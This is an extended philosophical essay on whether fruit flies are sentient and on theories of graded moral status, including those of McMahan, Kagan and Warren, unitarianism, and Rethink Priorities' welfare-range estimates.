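Barron and Klein do not extend this conclusion to every animal with neurons. A hungry roundworm moves around more until it comes across food, but a hungry ant can head for a place where it found food before. They think the ant needs a model of its surroundings and its own position in them, and the worm does not. They also exclude jellyfish and plants.

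Good evidence suggests that flies keep track of their own bodies. Fruit flies usually move towards light. According to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, flies with clipped or glued wings lose this preference and may even avoid light, even though the test does not involve flying. Damage to other organs doesn't have this effect. The change makes sense because a fly that cannot take off may be easier for predators to catch in the light. It could come from a model of the whole body, or from a much simpler switch that responds to damaged wings.

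Critics have mostly attacked the first step. Merker's evidence includes children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and seem to recognise familiar people. Those children may be conscious, but they cannot tell us, and some have remnants of cortex. Blindsight is evidence against the first step. People with damage to the visual cortex can sometimes point accurately at objects they say they cannot see, probably in part because visual signals still reach the midbrain. If so, the midbrain can guide behaviour without producing any visual experience that the person can report.

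Barron and Klein could reply that these patients are conscious in other ways, and that the theory concerns the capacity for any experience at all. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. The biologist Shelley Adamo objected that Barron and Klein had redefined consciousness instead of explaining it. A robot vacuum cleaner also maps a room and tracks its own position. If that isn't enough for experience, Barron and Klein need to explain what an insect's model has that the vacuum cleaner's lacks.

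If the argument succeeds, it excludes the fly without experience but leaves both the feeling fly and the neutral fly.

### Adamo's case against insect pain

Adamo has also argued, in papers from 2016 and 2019, that insects probably don't feel pain. One of her reasons is that behaviour is a poor guide to pain. Engineers can build robots that avoid damage, protect a broken part and learn from the experience, and hardly anyone thinks these robots are in pain. If simple circuits can produce pain-like behaviour, the same behaviour in an insect doesn't show that it feels anything.

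This is a strong objection to any argument from a single behaviour, but a weaker one to an argument that combines behaviour with biology. Engineers design a robot to act in a certain way, whereas flies evolved from ancestors they share with us and still detect heat with some of the same molecules as we do. This shared history gives us some reason to think that similar behaviour has similar causes. It's not a very strong reason, since our last common ancestor with flies lived more than 500 million years ago and may not have felt anything.

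Adamo's second reason concerns the brain. Human pain involves a network of regions that exchange a great deal of information, including regions that deal with emotion. She thinks the connections between the corresponding parts of an insect's brain are too limited for this kind of exchange. Brian Key, Oressia Zalucki and Deborah Brown reached a firmer conclusion about fruit flies in 2021. On their theory, an animal feels something only if its brain monitors and predicts its own processing. They argued that the pathways that process harmful stimuli in a fly's brain lack the connections to do this.

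The whole-brain connectome, published three years later, lets others check the claim about the fly's wiring. But no such map can show that experience depends on this sort of self-monitoring. Many scientists hold other theories, some of which require much less for experience. People used to argue that an animal must have a neocortex to be sentient, which would have excluded birds. Fischer and colleagues note that this view lost support after researchers found structures in birds' brains that seem to have similar functions.

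Her third reason is evolutionary. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, and insects are under pressure to keep their brains small. If feeling pain requires extra neurons, natural selection would favour insects that avoid injury without feeling pain, unless the feeling has some further benefit. This argument assumes that feeling pain is an additional process that needs its own neurons. If pain is simply what it's like to have a brain that weighs harms against rewards and learns from them, an insect that already does those things wouldn't need extra neurons to feel it.

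Adamo's arguments support caution about inferring pain from insect behaviour, and they may justify thinking that insect pain is unlikely, but they do not show that it is absent. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* points out that few experiments combine behavioural tests with recordings from the nervous system. Without both, it is hard to distinguish a reflex from a response that the brain has shaped. Such recordings would help, but evidence that the brain is involved would not by itself establish that the insect experiences anything.

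### How far "non-sentient" is warranted

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which several hundred others later signed. It claims that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect these animals would be irresponsible.

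The declaration is about consciousness, not pleasure and pain in particular, and a realistic possibility may still be quite unlikely. Someone could therefore sign it and still agree with Barrett, Miranda and colleagues that there is no scientific consensus on whether insects are sentient, or even think that fruit flies probably feel nothing.

"Possibly sentient" is a better description of adult fruit flies than "sentient" or "non-sentient". It also fits larvae, though the case for them is weaker. Calling flies non-sentient is accurate if it means only that nobody has shown them to be sentient, but it is misleading, because nobody has shown the opposite either. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that flies feel nothing, and the main arguments for it depend on disputed theories of what experience requires. The claim that flies feel pain also goes beyond the evidence, since each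 of the experiments above could be explained without feeling.

Much of the evidence concerns responses to heat, injury and threat, so it supports Chalmers's doubt that any real insect is like the neutral fly. More plausibly, fruit flies either have some unpleasant experiences or have no experiences at all.

Philosophers who need a clear example of an organism without sentience have better choices than the fruit fly. Sponges have no neurons, so they fail at least the first three criteria, as Barrett points out in discussing the review. Plants have no neurons either. A few researchers think that plants might be conscious, and plants respond to damage and to some of the drugs that affect us. Ether, for example, stops a Venus flytrap from closing. But this is better evidence that responding to drugs doesn't require feeling than that flytraps feel.

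*C. elegans* is a less secure example than a maple or a sponge would be. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine thinks it lacks the integrative brain regions that the second criterion requires, and because its wiring diagram is complete, their apparent absence is not just a gap in the research. Yet it has nociceptors and can learn to avoid things that harm it.

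## What would give an entity a status between the lowest and the full?

Many philosophers consider the capacity to feel pain sufficient for moral status. If fruit flies have this capacity, they share it with dogs and newborn babies. Most people would still rank a dog above a fly and a baby above a dog. They might justify this ranking by how sophisticated each one's mind is, its relationships with others, or what it could become. An early human embryo has no mind, yet some people think it matters more than any dog.

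### McMahan's two tiers

In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) restates a theory from his book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that divides beings at a *threshold of respect*. Everyone above it is a person, meaning someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Any child who understands that she has a future and can act for reasons is a person in this sense.

Below the threshold, we should be guided by what is good for a being, and we may weigh its interests against those of others. If killing one mouse were the only way to save two similar mice, the theory would permit it. Above the threshold, we owe people respect, which rules out this kind of weighing in all but extreme cases. Killing one person is also just as wrong as killing another, even if one would lose more by dying.

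How wrong it is to kill a being below the threshold depends on its *time-relative interest* in staying alive. This interest is stronger if the being's future would be better and if the being is more psychologically unified with that future. As *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains, an early embryo has no psychology, so it has no such connection to the adult it could become. A newborn has a slight connection.

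Suppose a being's interest in survival equals the good in its future, in arbitrary units, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of its connection to that future. To use invented numbers, a newborn with 80 units ahead of it and a connection of 0.02 would have an interest of 1.6, and a dog with 5 units and a connection of 0.4 would have an interest of 2. The embryo also has 80 units ahead of it, but its connection is 0, so it has no interest in survival. A feeling fly with 0.01 units and a connection of 0.01 would have an interest of 0.0001. The neutral fly would have no interest in survival unless neutral experiences are good for it, and the fly without experience would have none.

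Different numbers could put the newborn above the dog, but on this theory neither has the protection a person has. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* calls such results controversial. Setting aside the effects on others, killing a human with no more capacity for a unified mental life than an animal is no worse than killing the animal.

McMahan denies that animals like dogs are replaceable. If someone kills a contented dog, breeding another equally contented one doesn't make up for what the first dog lost. A fly may be replaceable if it has no memories or desires that connect it to its own future. It would then resemble McMahan's creature that lives only in the present, whose painless replacement by a duplicate he thinks would hardly matter.

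A dog therefore has more to lose than a fly, but the two-tier theory gives them the same status. Equal pains count equally in both, and we may sacrifice either one for the greater good. McMahan considers adding a second threshold to make room for a status in between and avoid a sudden jump at a single threshold. Beings between the two thresholds would have some protection against sacrifice, which would increase with their capacities. We might be allowed to kill a being just above the lower threshold to prevent a harm slightly greater than its death, but we could kill one just below the upper threshold only to prevent a far greater harm.

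McMahan puts very young children, some higher animals and many people with severe, lifelong cognitive disabilities in the middle tier. A newborn has little or no self-awareness, so on its capacities alone it might start below that tier, as might a dog. The child would move up through the tier as her mind developed, while an adult chimpanzee would stay at the same level.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues that status rises with mental sophistication among animals as well as between animals and persons. His argument has two premises:

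- The features that give beings moral status come in degrees.
- Unless something prevents it, beings with more of those features count for more.

Taken literally, this would give every animal a slightly different status from any other whose mind was slightly different. But Kagan thinks that moral rules have to suit the people who will use them, and nobody can investigate an animal's mind before every encounter. He therefore expects the best rules to contain only about half a dozen levels, and to sort animals by species or by some broader group. He suggests five levels below persons, purely as an illustration:

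1. Dolphins, whales, great apes and squid
2. Dogs, pigs and parrots
3. Rabbits, cows and squirrels
4. Other birds, fish and reptiles
5. Insects and spiders

The rules would allow exceptions for obvious cases. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and starts writing poetry and discussing its plans for next summer. It would still be a dog, but it should have the same status as we do.

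Unlike McMahan's two-tier theory, Kagan's hierarchy gives a fly's pain less weight than an equal pain in a dog. His second premise has to justify this difference even when the two animals have the same amount at stake, and it isn't obvious that it can. Unitarians, who think that everything with moral status has the same status, deny that it can. Kagan still calls the way people treat animals now a moral horror, and he doesn't think animals' lower status excuses it.

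Kagan credits a fly with minimal agency and "perhaps" sentience. His example of the unfeeling robots suggests he thinks agency can be enough for moral status, so even the fly without experience might be on the lowest level. All three versions of the fly would then have the same status in practice, and we wouldn't need to know which one is real.

Kagan's scale would put a newborn quite low if it measured only what the newborn can do now. But Kagan also gives weight to *modal personhood*, the fact that a being could have been a person, to explain why a human with a severe cognitive disability should rank above an animal with a similar mind. McMahan has pointed out that if it matters that someone could have been a person, it should also matter that someone still could become one. That would raise the newborn's status. An early embryo has none of the capacities on Kagan's scale, so any status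 it had would come entirely from what it could become.

### Warren's seven principles

Mary Anne Warren thought it was a mistake to look for a single property that settles how much everything matters. In *Moral Status: Obligations to Persons and Other Living Things* (1997), she proposes seven principles, which we have to apply together:

- *Respect for life*: we should not kill or harm living things without a good reason.
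- *Anti-cruelty*: we should not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important to beings with a stronger status.
- *Agents' rights*: all moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
- *Human rights*: humans who are sentient but are not moral agents have the same rights, so far as their capacities allow.
- *Ecological*: living things that are important to their ecosystems have a stronger status than their own properties would give them, and species and habitats may too.
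- *Interspecific*: animals that live in communities with people also have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
- *Transitivity of respect*: moral agents should respect each other's beliefs about what has moral status, where this is feasible and morally permissible.

Warren adds a sliding scale for sentient animals. The more sophisticated an animal's mind, the better the reason someone needs for killing or hurting it. Killing a monkey therefore takes more justification than killing a mouse, and killing a mouse takes more than killing an insect.

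On this theory, a dog is fairly high on the sliding scale, and a pet dog has a further claim that a wolf with an equally sophisticated mind lacks. A newborn has full basic rights because it is human and sentient. An early embryo is alive but not sentient, so it has only the weak protection owed to all living things. Many people revere human embryos, which gives others some reason to treat embryos respectfully, but not at the expense of a pregnant woman's rights.

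The fly without experience and the neutral fly have the same weak protection as the embryo, and the feeling fly has a little more. If fruit flies were important to a forest's ecology, the ecological principle would raise the status of flies in that forest, but not of a fly in a city kitchen.

Warren's theory matches ordinary opinion better than McMahan's or Kagan's, particularly about newborns, partly because it includes a separate principle for each thing that people care about. Some of these principles may not concern moral status at all. If we protect a fly because a forest depends on it, we seem to be acting for the sake of the forest, or of the animals that live there. That reason looks indirect, like a geneticist's reason for protecting a valuable stock of flies.

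A similar problem arises for transitivity of respect. DeGrazia and Millum say in *Moral Status* that if someone regards an object such as a shrine or idol as sacred, other people may have a reason to treat it with care, but the reason comes from that person's interests. The object itself doesn't acquire moral status.

### Do relationships give status to everyone?

Several other philosophers think relationships affect moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Eva Kittay thinks being someone's child is enough for full status, while Bonnie Steinbock thinks it only strengthens a status that a being already has. Elizabeth Anderson thinks rights depend partly on whether a being and a moral agent can adjust their behaviour to each other. A rat can't do this with most people, but it might with someone who keeps and loves rats.

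McMahan objects that a relationship gives reasons only to those in it, while moral status is supposed to give reasons to everyone. If a human baby had a strong claim to life only because she belonged to the human community, a Martian who landed on Earth would have no such reason not to kill her. Humans would likewise have no such reason to spare a Martian baby.

This is a good objection to basing moral status on a being's relationship with the person deciding how to treat it. The objection is less clearly effective against Warren, who could say that everyone, including visitors from elsewhere, should take account of a dog's place in its community. But we would still need to know why. It is worse for a visitor to kill a pet dog than a similar stray, because he also wrongs the family that loved the pet. If that explains the whole difference, both dogs have the same moral status. Otherwise,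 something about the pet itself must give outsiders an additional reason not to kill it, and it's hard to see what this could be when the two dogs have the same feelings and abilities.

Basing moral status on relationships can also give the wrong being the higher status. A much-loved dog has closer ties to human society than a baby whom everyone has abandoned, yet few people would conclude that the dog has the stronger right to life.

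### What an embryo could become

The writer Sam Harris compares a fly with a three-day-old human embryo, which he describes as a blastocyst of 150 cells. A fly has more than 100,000 cells in its brain alone. He concludes that anyone concerned about suffering should worry more about killing flies than embryos at this stage. An embryo usually has only about eight cells at three days and becomes a blastocyst at five or six, but this doesn't affect his argument, because the embryo has no neurons at either stage.

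Harris's comparison refutes the claim that destroying these embryos is wrong because they suffer. It also creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks that moral status depends only on present mental capacities and still ranks the embryo above the fly. But it doesn't show that flies suffer, since we can't infer that from the number of neurons. If real fruit flies have no experience, neither the fly nor the embryo suffers. Most people who want to protect embryos don't claim that embryos feel anything. They think embryos matter because they are human, have souls, or can become people like us, and none of these reasons depends on how many neurons an embryo has.

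Harris replies separately to the appeal to what an embryo can become. He says that any cell with a nucleus could become a human being with the right manipulations, so we destroy potential people whenever we scratch our noses. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* raises a similar problem. An unfertilised egg and a sperm could together become an adult, but opponents of abortion rarely think that the pair has full moral status.

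One response distinguishes two kinds of potential. A being has *intrinsic* potential to become rational if it will develop that way by itself, given food, shelter and so on. It has *extrinsic* potential if someone would have to supply part of what makes the development possible. An embryo's potential is largely intrinsic, whereas a skin cell could become a person only through something like cloning.

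McMahan doubts that this difference matters morally. In his update of an example from the philosopher Michael Tooley, a kitten receives gene therapy that will make it grow up to be rational. The kitten's potential is extrinsic before the therapy and intrinsic immediately afterwards. McMahan thinks the therapy gives us no more reason to spare the kitten than we had before. He also thinks we would have no more reason not to reverse the therapy than we had to give it.

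The kitten is a powerful counterexample to the claim that potential gives full moral status, but it is less decisive against the more modest view that the treated kitten matters slightly more than an ordinary one. Many people would probably hesitate before killing the treated kitten, which could seem to support that view. But they might hesitate because they are curious about what it would become, or because they feel that a rational cat would be a wonderful thing to have in the world, and neither is a reason to spare the kitten for its own sake.

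Joel Feinberg objects that having the potential to acquire a right is different from having the right. Someone who may become president of the United States can't yet command the army, and a child who will be entitled to manage her own property when she grows up isn't entitled to do so now. So even if an embryo will one day have a right to life, it doesn't follow that it has one already.

Feinberg's objection leaves open whether potential could give an embryo something less than a right to life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that we treat people differently because of their potential, as when we give musical children scholarships or educate children so that they will be able to vote. But these children already have interests that education serves, and we expect them to benefit from it later, as people. If an embryo dies, there is never a later person for whom we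 should have preserved anything.

Don Marquis would reply that killing the embryo is wrong because it deprives the embryo of a future like ours, full of experiences, projects and relationships. On McMahan's account, though, the embryo has no time-relative interest in that future, because it has no psychological connection to the person who would enjoy it. McMahan also argues that none of us was ever an early embryo, because we began to exist only when our brains could support consciousness. If he is right, an early embryo can produce a person, as an egg and a sperm can, but cannot become one.

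Two philosophers try to give potential a limited role. Steinbock thinks it can only raise a status that a being already has. On her view, potential might explain why a newborn ranks above a dog, but it would do nothing for an early embryo, which has no status to raise. Elizabeth Harman's paper *Creation Ethics* (1999) treats potential as enough for partial status. This would give certain embryos the intermediate status that many people think they have.

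Among embryos and fetuses, Harman gives moral status only to those that will in fact become persons. One that will die before then, from whatever cause, has no status, so an early abortion doesn't kill anything that matters for its own sake. A woman who intends to continue her pregnancy still has a reason to protect the fetus, because it will become her child. But someone deciding whether to destroy an embryo can't find out its status first, because its status depends on what she decides. Harman later revised her view.

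Neither a fly nor a dog has the potential to become rational in any relevant sense. But if potential raises moral status generally, it presumably does so at the bottom of the scale too. A fruit fly larva that will grow into an adult that can feel would then have slightly more status than its present nervous system alone would justify.

### The argument from species overlap

The theories agree fairly closely about the fly and disagree most about the newborn and the embryo:

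| | McMahan's two tiers | Kagan's hierarchy | Warren's principles | Harman's early view of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling fly | Its pain counts, but it loses almost nothing by dying | Lowest animal level | Low on the sliding scale | Potential adds nothing |
| Dog | Its pain counts, and it loses more by dying | Second animal level | Higher on the scale, and higher still as a pet | Potential adds nothing |
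| Newborn | A slight interest in staying alive | Low on present capacities, higher if potential counts | Full basic rights | At least some status |
| Early embryo | No interest in staying alive | Nothing from its capacities | Weak protection as a living thing | Some status if it will become a person |

A newborn might outrank a dog because it will become a person, but this explanation doesn't apply to every human. Some humans are born with cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never have mental capacities greater than a dog's. Most of us still think they have full moral status. Proponents of the *argument from species overlap*, also known as the argument from marginal cases, ask what could justify ranking them above the dog.

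McMahan (2000) presents this as a dilemma in *Animal Ethics*. If some humans and some animals have similar psychological capacities, those capacities can't explain why every human ranks above every animal. We have to find another explanation or give up the belief in a fundamental moral difference between all humans and all animals.

Not every disability raises the problem. Someone with advanced dementia was once a person, and McMahan finds it plausible that she keeps the status she had then, despite losing her abilities. Similarly, we think we can wrong the dead by breaking promises to them, even though they have no abilities left. But the problem remains for someone who has never been a person, because she has no earlier status to keep.

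The most direct answer is that being human is itself what matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that "it's a human being" is a good reason for treating someone differently, whereas "he's white" is not. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* replies that the first reason may seem compelling to us only because we are human, just as the second may seem compelling to white supremacists. To show that the comparison is unfair, a defender of Williams would need to explain why being human matters.

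Defenders often say humans are rational by nature, even if some never develop that ability. DeGrazia and Millum object that every human belongs to many kinds, including primates, mammals and vertebrates, and see no reason to single out the species. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, also rejects this appeal to the nature of the kind.

The philosopher Rahul Kumar's version depends more on the individual. On one reading, he holds that every human has an inner tendency to develop rationality, even if something blocks it. McMahan answers that this may be false of a human who lacks some of the genes for normal brain growth. It would also be strange if such a genetic difference mattered so much. If two people had severe disabilities, one because the action of normal genes was blocked and the other because those genes were missing, only the first would have full status, even if the second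 had greater abilities.

Kagan's appeal to modal personhood avoids the genetic question because it concerns what someone could have been. It gives a human with a severe disability a higher status than an animal with an equal mind, though not necessarily as high as ours. But people disagree about whether an unrealised possibility can matter this much. A dog could also have been a person if somebody had invented the supervitamin in time. Kagan has to explain why the human's possibility of being a person was close enough to count when the dog's was not.

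Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum offer what may be the best reply, because they look for a difference in what the individual can do now. Their example is a beginner at the piano who slowly presses the right keys while a teacher guides her. She is doing an incomplete version of playing the piano, rather than playing it badly. In the same way, when a baby and her mother take turns smiling, the baby is doing an incomplete version of following a rule. They argue that since the capacity to reason raises a being's status, a capacity for this incomplete version should raise it too.

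The theory covers many disabled humans because their carers can reasonably aim to develop the person's ability to reason, even if they know it will never fully develop. A dog may play much the same game with its owner, but it can flourish without learning to reason, so the owner has no reason to aim for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this account establishes a higher status than a dog's without guaranteeing full status, which would make it an intermediate status.

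Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account may still rely on species. A disabled child and a dog might respond to smiles in exactly the same way. On this account, they differ because reasoning is part of a flourishing life for a human but not for a dog. If that standard comes from what is normal for humans, the account has to explain why a species norm should affect how much an individual matters. Jaworska and Tannenbaum can reply that carers are right to want more for the child, but a critic may wonder whether this shows that the child has a higher status or only that her disability is a greater misfortune.

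Those who accept the argument from species overlap don't have to treat disabled people worse. McMahan concludes in *Our Fellow Creatures* that none of the arguments he examines gives us a reason to treat animals less well than humans with similar capacities and potential. We could act on this conclusion by treating the animals much better. The argument also doesn't remove the reasons that parents, carers and fellow citizens have to look after people with disabilities, even if those reasons come from relationships rather than moral status.

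The overlap can extend as far as the fruit fly. Some infants are born without the higher parts of the brain and will never be conscious. DeGrazia and Millum doubt that being human is enough to give these infants moral status. On a theory that requires sentience, a fly that can feel would have slightly more moral status than such an infant, who would have none. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to say either that something other than present or future experience gives the infant moral status, or that the reasons for treating the infant with care come from the people who love it.

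## Are degrees of moral status needed at all?

McMahan, Kagan and Warren all give persons a higher moral status than flies. Unitarians disagree because they think everything with moral status has it equally. On their view, if we should usually put a person before a fly, that is because the person has far more to gain or lose. Unitarianism leaves no room for primitive or intermediate moral status, so a fly either has the same status as we do or has none.

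### Equal consideration

Peter Singer's *principle of equal consideration of interests* requires us to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. Two pains of equal intensity and duration are equally bad, whether a human or a mouse feels them.

Singer doesn't conclude that we should treat humans and mice alike. In a passage that Jason Schukraft quotes in Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, he says a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse because she remembers more, understands more of what is happening to her and can dread what comes next.

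As in the burning house case, unitarians can say that a person loses more by dying. Elizabeth Harman, another unitarian, points out that a sudden, painless death harms a healthy adult in ways it does not harm a cat: it ruins her plans, leaves her life with a shape she would not have chosen, and takes away her chance to say goodbye.

For Singer, the principle applies only to the feeling fly, since the other two have no interests. A unitarian who accepted van der Deijl's argument about beings with a welfare level of zero would have to give even the watching fly the same moral status as a person.

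### Does any property make a being count for more?

Wendler (2023) argues in *Life without degrees of moral status* that no property raises the moral status of a being that already has some. In *Degrees of Moral Status*, he directs the argument at "two-factor" accounts, which use one property, such as sentience, to explain why a being matters at all and another, such as rationality, to explain why some beings matter more. He thinks these accounts face two challenges, which he calls the problem of relevance and the need for a threshold.

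Pain illustrates the problem of relevance. If rationality raised a being's status in the way these accounts suppose, the same pain would matter more in a more rational being. But a mathematician's headache doesn't seem to matter more because she can do algebra. Nor do we think a baby's pain counts for less than an equal pain in an adult, though the baby's mind is much simpler. Rationality does give us a reason to treat an adult differently from a baby in other ways, such as getting her consent before we operate on her, but not a reason to give her pain extra weight.

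If moral status kept rising with rationality, more rational people would matter more, which is a familiar problem. To avoid it, defenders of a two-factor account have to specify a threshold above which greater rationality no longer raises status.

According to the publisher's description of Wendler's book, if moral status has degrees, robots or genetically enhanced humans could come to matter much more than we do, and might be justified in caging us, experimenting on us and eating us. That would be terrible for us, but it doesn't show that degrees of status are impossible. Someone who believes in degrees could also reply that persons already have the highest status there is.

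Unitarians have to defend their claim that everyone counts equally. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that a being either has interests or does not, so having them can be a basis for equal worth. *Misadventures of Sentience* objects that we could just as well treat having interests as a matter of degree, since some beings have stronger and more complex interests than others. If Cochrane can ignore those differences, it is hard to see why defenders of personhood cannot ignore differences in rationality.

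Singer's principle is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares interests rather than the beings that have them. A burn is bad because of how it feels. If two burns feel the same, a unitarian can ask what else could make one worse, without first showing that the victims are equal in some other respect.

### Giving up the concept

The philosophers Benjamin Sachs and Oscar Horta have gone further than most unitarians and proposed dropping the concept of moral status. A simple case for doing so is that once we know what a fly can feel, what it wants and what would harm it, we can ask directly how to treat it. If we add that it has low moral status, we are either summarising the answer or discounting the fly's interests, and discounting them needs its own justification.

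Schukraft discusses a related view held by James Rachels, who thought that different characteristics are relevant to different kinds of treatment. The ability to feel pain gives us a reason not to torture a being, self-consciousness gives us a reason not to humiliate it, and autonomy gives us a reason not to coerce it. A fly that can feel pain would have moral standing with respect to torture and probably none with respect to humiliation. Schukraft replies that we can accept all this and still say that a being either has moral standing or lacks it. Adults and infants both have it, for example, though it is usually wrong to restrict an adult's movements and usually wrong not to restrict an infant's.

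The philosopher Nicolas Delon, commenting on Schukraft's analysis, keeps the concept but defines a being's moral status as the treatment we owe it. We may then have stronger obligations to some animals than to others because their interests are stronger, more complex or more numerous, even though equal interests count equally. He thinks even Singer's theory is hierarchical in this sense. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI*, uses the same idea to avoid Wendler's challenge by grading the protections we owe to possibly conscious AI systems rather than the systems' importance.

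Dropping the concept of moral status would discourage people from citing a fly's low status as if it explained why the fly's pain matters less. But we would still need a way to say that a fly, unlike a fingernail, might matter for its own sake. Philosophers would also still disagree about whether equal pains count equally, since Singer and Kagan could state their whole dispute about pain without the words "moral status".

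### How well or badly can a fly's life go?

The unitarian explanation depends on persons having more at stake than flies. Schukraft uses the term *capacity for welfare* for the range between the best and worst lives a being could have, as distinct from how well its life actually goes. A pig in a cramped crate on a factory farm has a bad life, but we think the crate is a tragedy because her life could go much better.

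To assess a pig's capacity for welfare, we have to decide which possibilities to include. If a god could give the pig superhuman intelligence, her life might become wonderful, but that has no bearing on how to treat ordinary pigs. If we count only what can happen to her inside a crate, her capacity is tiny. Schukraft therefore includes only the variation that is normal for the pig's species.

How a fly's capacity compares with ours also depends on what welfare is:

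- On *objective list* theories, welfare consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and wisdom. A fly can have few of these, if any, so its capacity is much smaller than ours.
- On *desire* theories, welfare consists of getting what one wants. People have more complex desires than insects do, but not necessarily more or stronger ones. A honeybee might want to visit every flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis might want to mate more strongly than any human has ever wanted anything.
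- On *hedonism*, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so we need to know how intense a fly's pleasures and pains can be.

Understanding can make pain worse, as in Singer's cancer example, but it can also make pain easier to bear. Schukraft knows that a painful visit to the doctor is worthwhile and will soon be over, but his dog doesn't know this at the vet. Evolution might also have given simpler animals more intense pain. If pain teaches an animal what to avoid, a clever animal may learn from mild pain while a less clever one needs stronger pain. Humans might then, on average, feel the mildest pain of any animal.

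Schukraft answers that these arguments concern how much animals usually suffer, not how much they could suffer. Complex minds can suffer in more ways. Physical and emotional torture together are presumably worse than physical torture alone, so he thinks complexity widens the range of possible suffering.

This is plausible if our physical pains can be about as intense as a fly's. But if a burn hurt a fly a hundred times as much as it hurts us, our capacity for grief and humiliation might not make up the difference. If it didn't, a unitarian would have to say that the fly's burn matters more than ours. Someone who believes in degrees of status could still give priority to the person, so the two views can lead to different decisions.

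### Estimates for insects

*Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer 2023) presents the research organisation's estimates of these differences for eleven farmed species. An animal's *welfare range* is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. The project assumes hedonism, so an animal's welfare range represents how intense its pleasures and pains can be. It also assumes unitarianism, so it does not discount any animal's welfare for lower moral status.

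Nobody can measure these intensities directly, so the researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain do for an animal, such as helping it learn or compare its options. They then looked for evidence of more than a hundred traits that might relate to those functions. One is *reversal learning*, the ability to stop making a response that used to bring a reward.

Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the researchers turned this evidence into numbers:

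1. Reviewers judged how likely a species was to have each trait. "Likely yes" meant a probability of 75–100%, and "likely no" meant 0–25%. If they found no relevant evidence, they answered "unknown", which the model treated as zero.
2. A computer used these probabilities to simulate which traits the species has, and repeated this 10,000 times. It compared each total with the score for humans, who the researchers assumed have every trait. Several models did this with different formulas.
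3. The researchers adjusted the results for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than we do, and multiplied them by the probability that the species is sentient.

The table gives the median probability of sentience from Duffy and the final welfare ranges from Rethink Priorities, which still lists these figures on its website. A human's welfare range is 1.

| Species | Probability of sentience | Welfare range (median) | 5th to 95th percentile |
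|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.973 | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.904 | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Bee | 0.422 | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Fruit fly | 0.329 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Black soldier fly | 0.218 | 0.013 | 0–0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

Of the species with estimated welfare ranges, the black soldier fly, which people farm, is the closest to the fruit fly. Its median estimate is about a seventy-seventh of the human range, but the interval runs from zero to almost a fifth. These figures account for the possibility that the fly feels nothing. The estimate would be higher if it were certain that the fly feels, probably by several times.

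The mean, rather than the median, is the right figure for adding up expected harms. In a version of the calculation that Duffy reports, the black soldier fly's median is 0.014 but its mean is 0.044, because a few of the possible values are very high. Using the mean reduces the number of flies whose combined range equals one human's from about 71 to about 23.

Even the wide intervals leave out some of the uncertainty because, as Duffy notes, they assume the project's overall method is sound. Duffy's alternative version gives a neuron-count model a ninth of the weight, which hardly changes the black soldier fly's median. But if the welfare range depended only on the number of neurons, a fruit fly's would be about one six-hundred-thousandth of a human's.

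In this scoring, "likely no" stands for a probability of about an eighth on average, so in a model that simply compares totals, an animal that probably lacks every trait would score about an eighth as much as a human, before the adjustments for sentience and the speed of experience. An animal that nobody has studied would score zero. This could make the estimates too high for well-studied animals with few of the traits and too low for little-studied ones.

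Fischer acknowledges other problems. The models treat each trait as present or absent, though some animals learn reversals much faster than others. They also rank bees above salmon, which he finds implausible, but he kept the result because he had no principled way to correct it. He calls the estimates placeholders but argues that they are the best available.

That may be right, but the estimates can't show whether unitarianism is true, because they assume it. Rethink Priorities says anyone who rejects unitarianism could reasonably discount the estimates, though it considers the alternative very hard to defend.

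### Counting the same difference twice

To show the effect of such a discount, Schukraft defines *status-adjusted welfare* as an amount of welfare multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that represents moral status. Unitarians use 1 for every being with moral status. Suppose, for illustration, that a fly that can feel has 0.01 of a human's capacity for welfare, and that someone who believes in degrees of moral status gives it a status weight of 0.1.

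| | Unitarian view | Status weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The fly's greatest suffering, compared with a human's greatest suffering | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Number of flies whose greatest suffering adds up to a human's | 100 | 1,000 |
| The fly's greatest suffering, compared with an equal amount in a human | 1 | 0.1 |

On both views, the human's greatest suffering can matter far more than the fly's. The views differ on whether the fly's suffering should count for less than the same amount of suffering in a human.

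The natural reason for choosing a status weight of 0.1 is that the fly has a very simple mind. But that simplicity may also be why its greatest suffering is only a hundredth of ours. If so, we have reduced the importance of its suffering twice for the same reason. The problem is worse if capacity for welfare directly determines status. The status weight would then be 0.01 too, so the fly's greatest suffering would count for 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 of a human's.

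Schukraft thinks status might depend instead on features such as self-awareness, which also affect capacity for welfare. Delon worries that this still counts the same thing twice. He accepts that there would be no double counting if the features that raised status did not involve welfare at all. But then the problem of relevance returns, because he can't see why features unrelated to what can benefit or harm a being should affect how we treat it.

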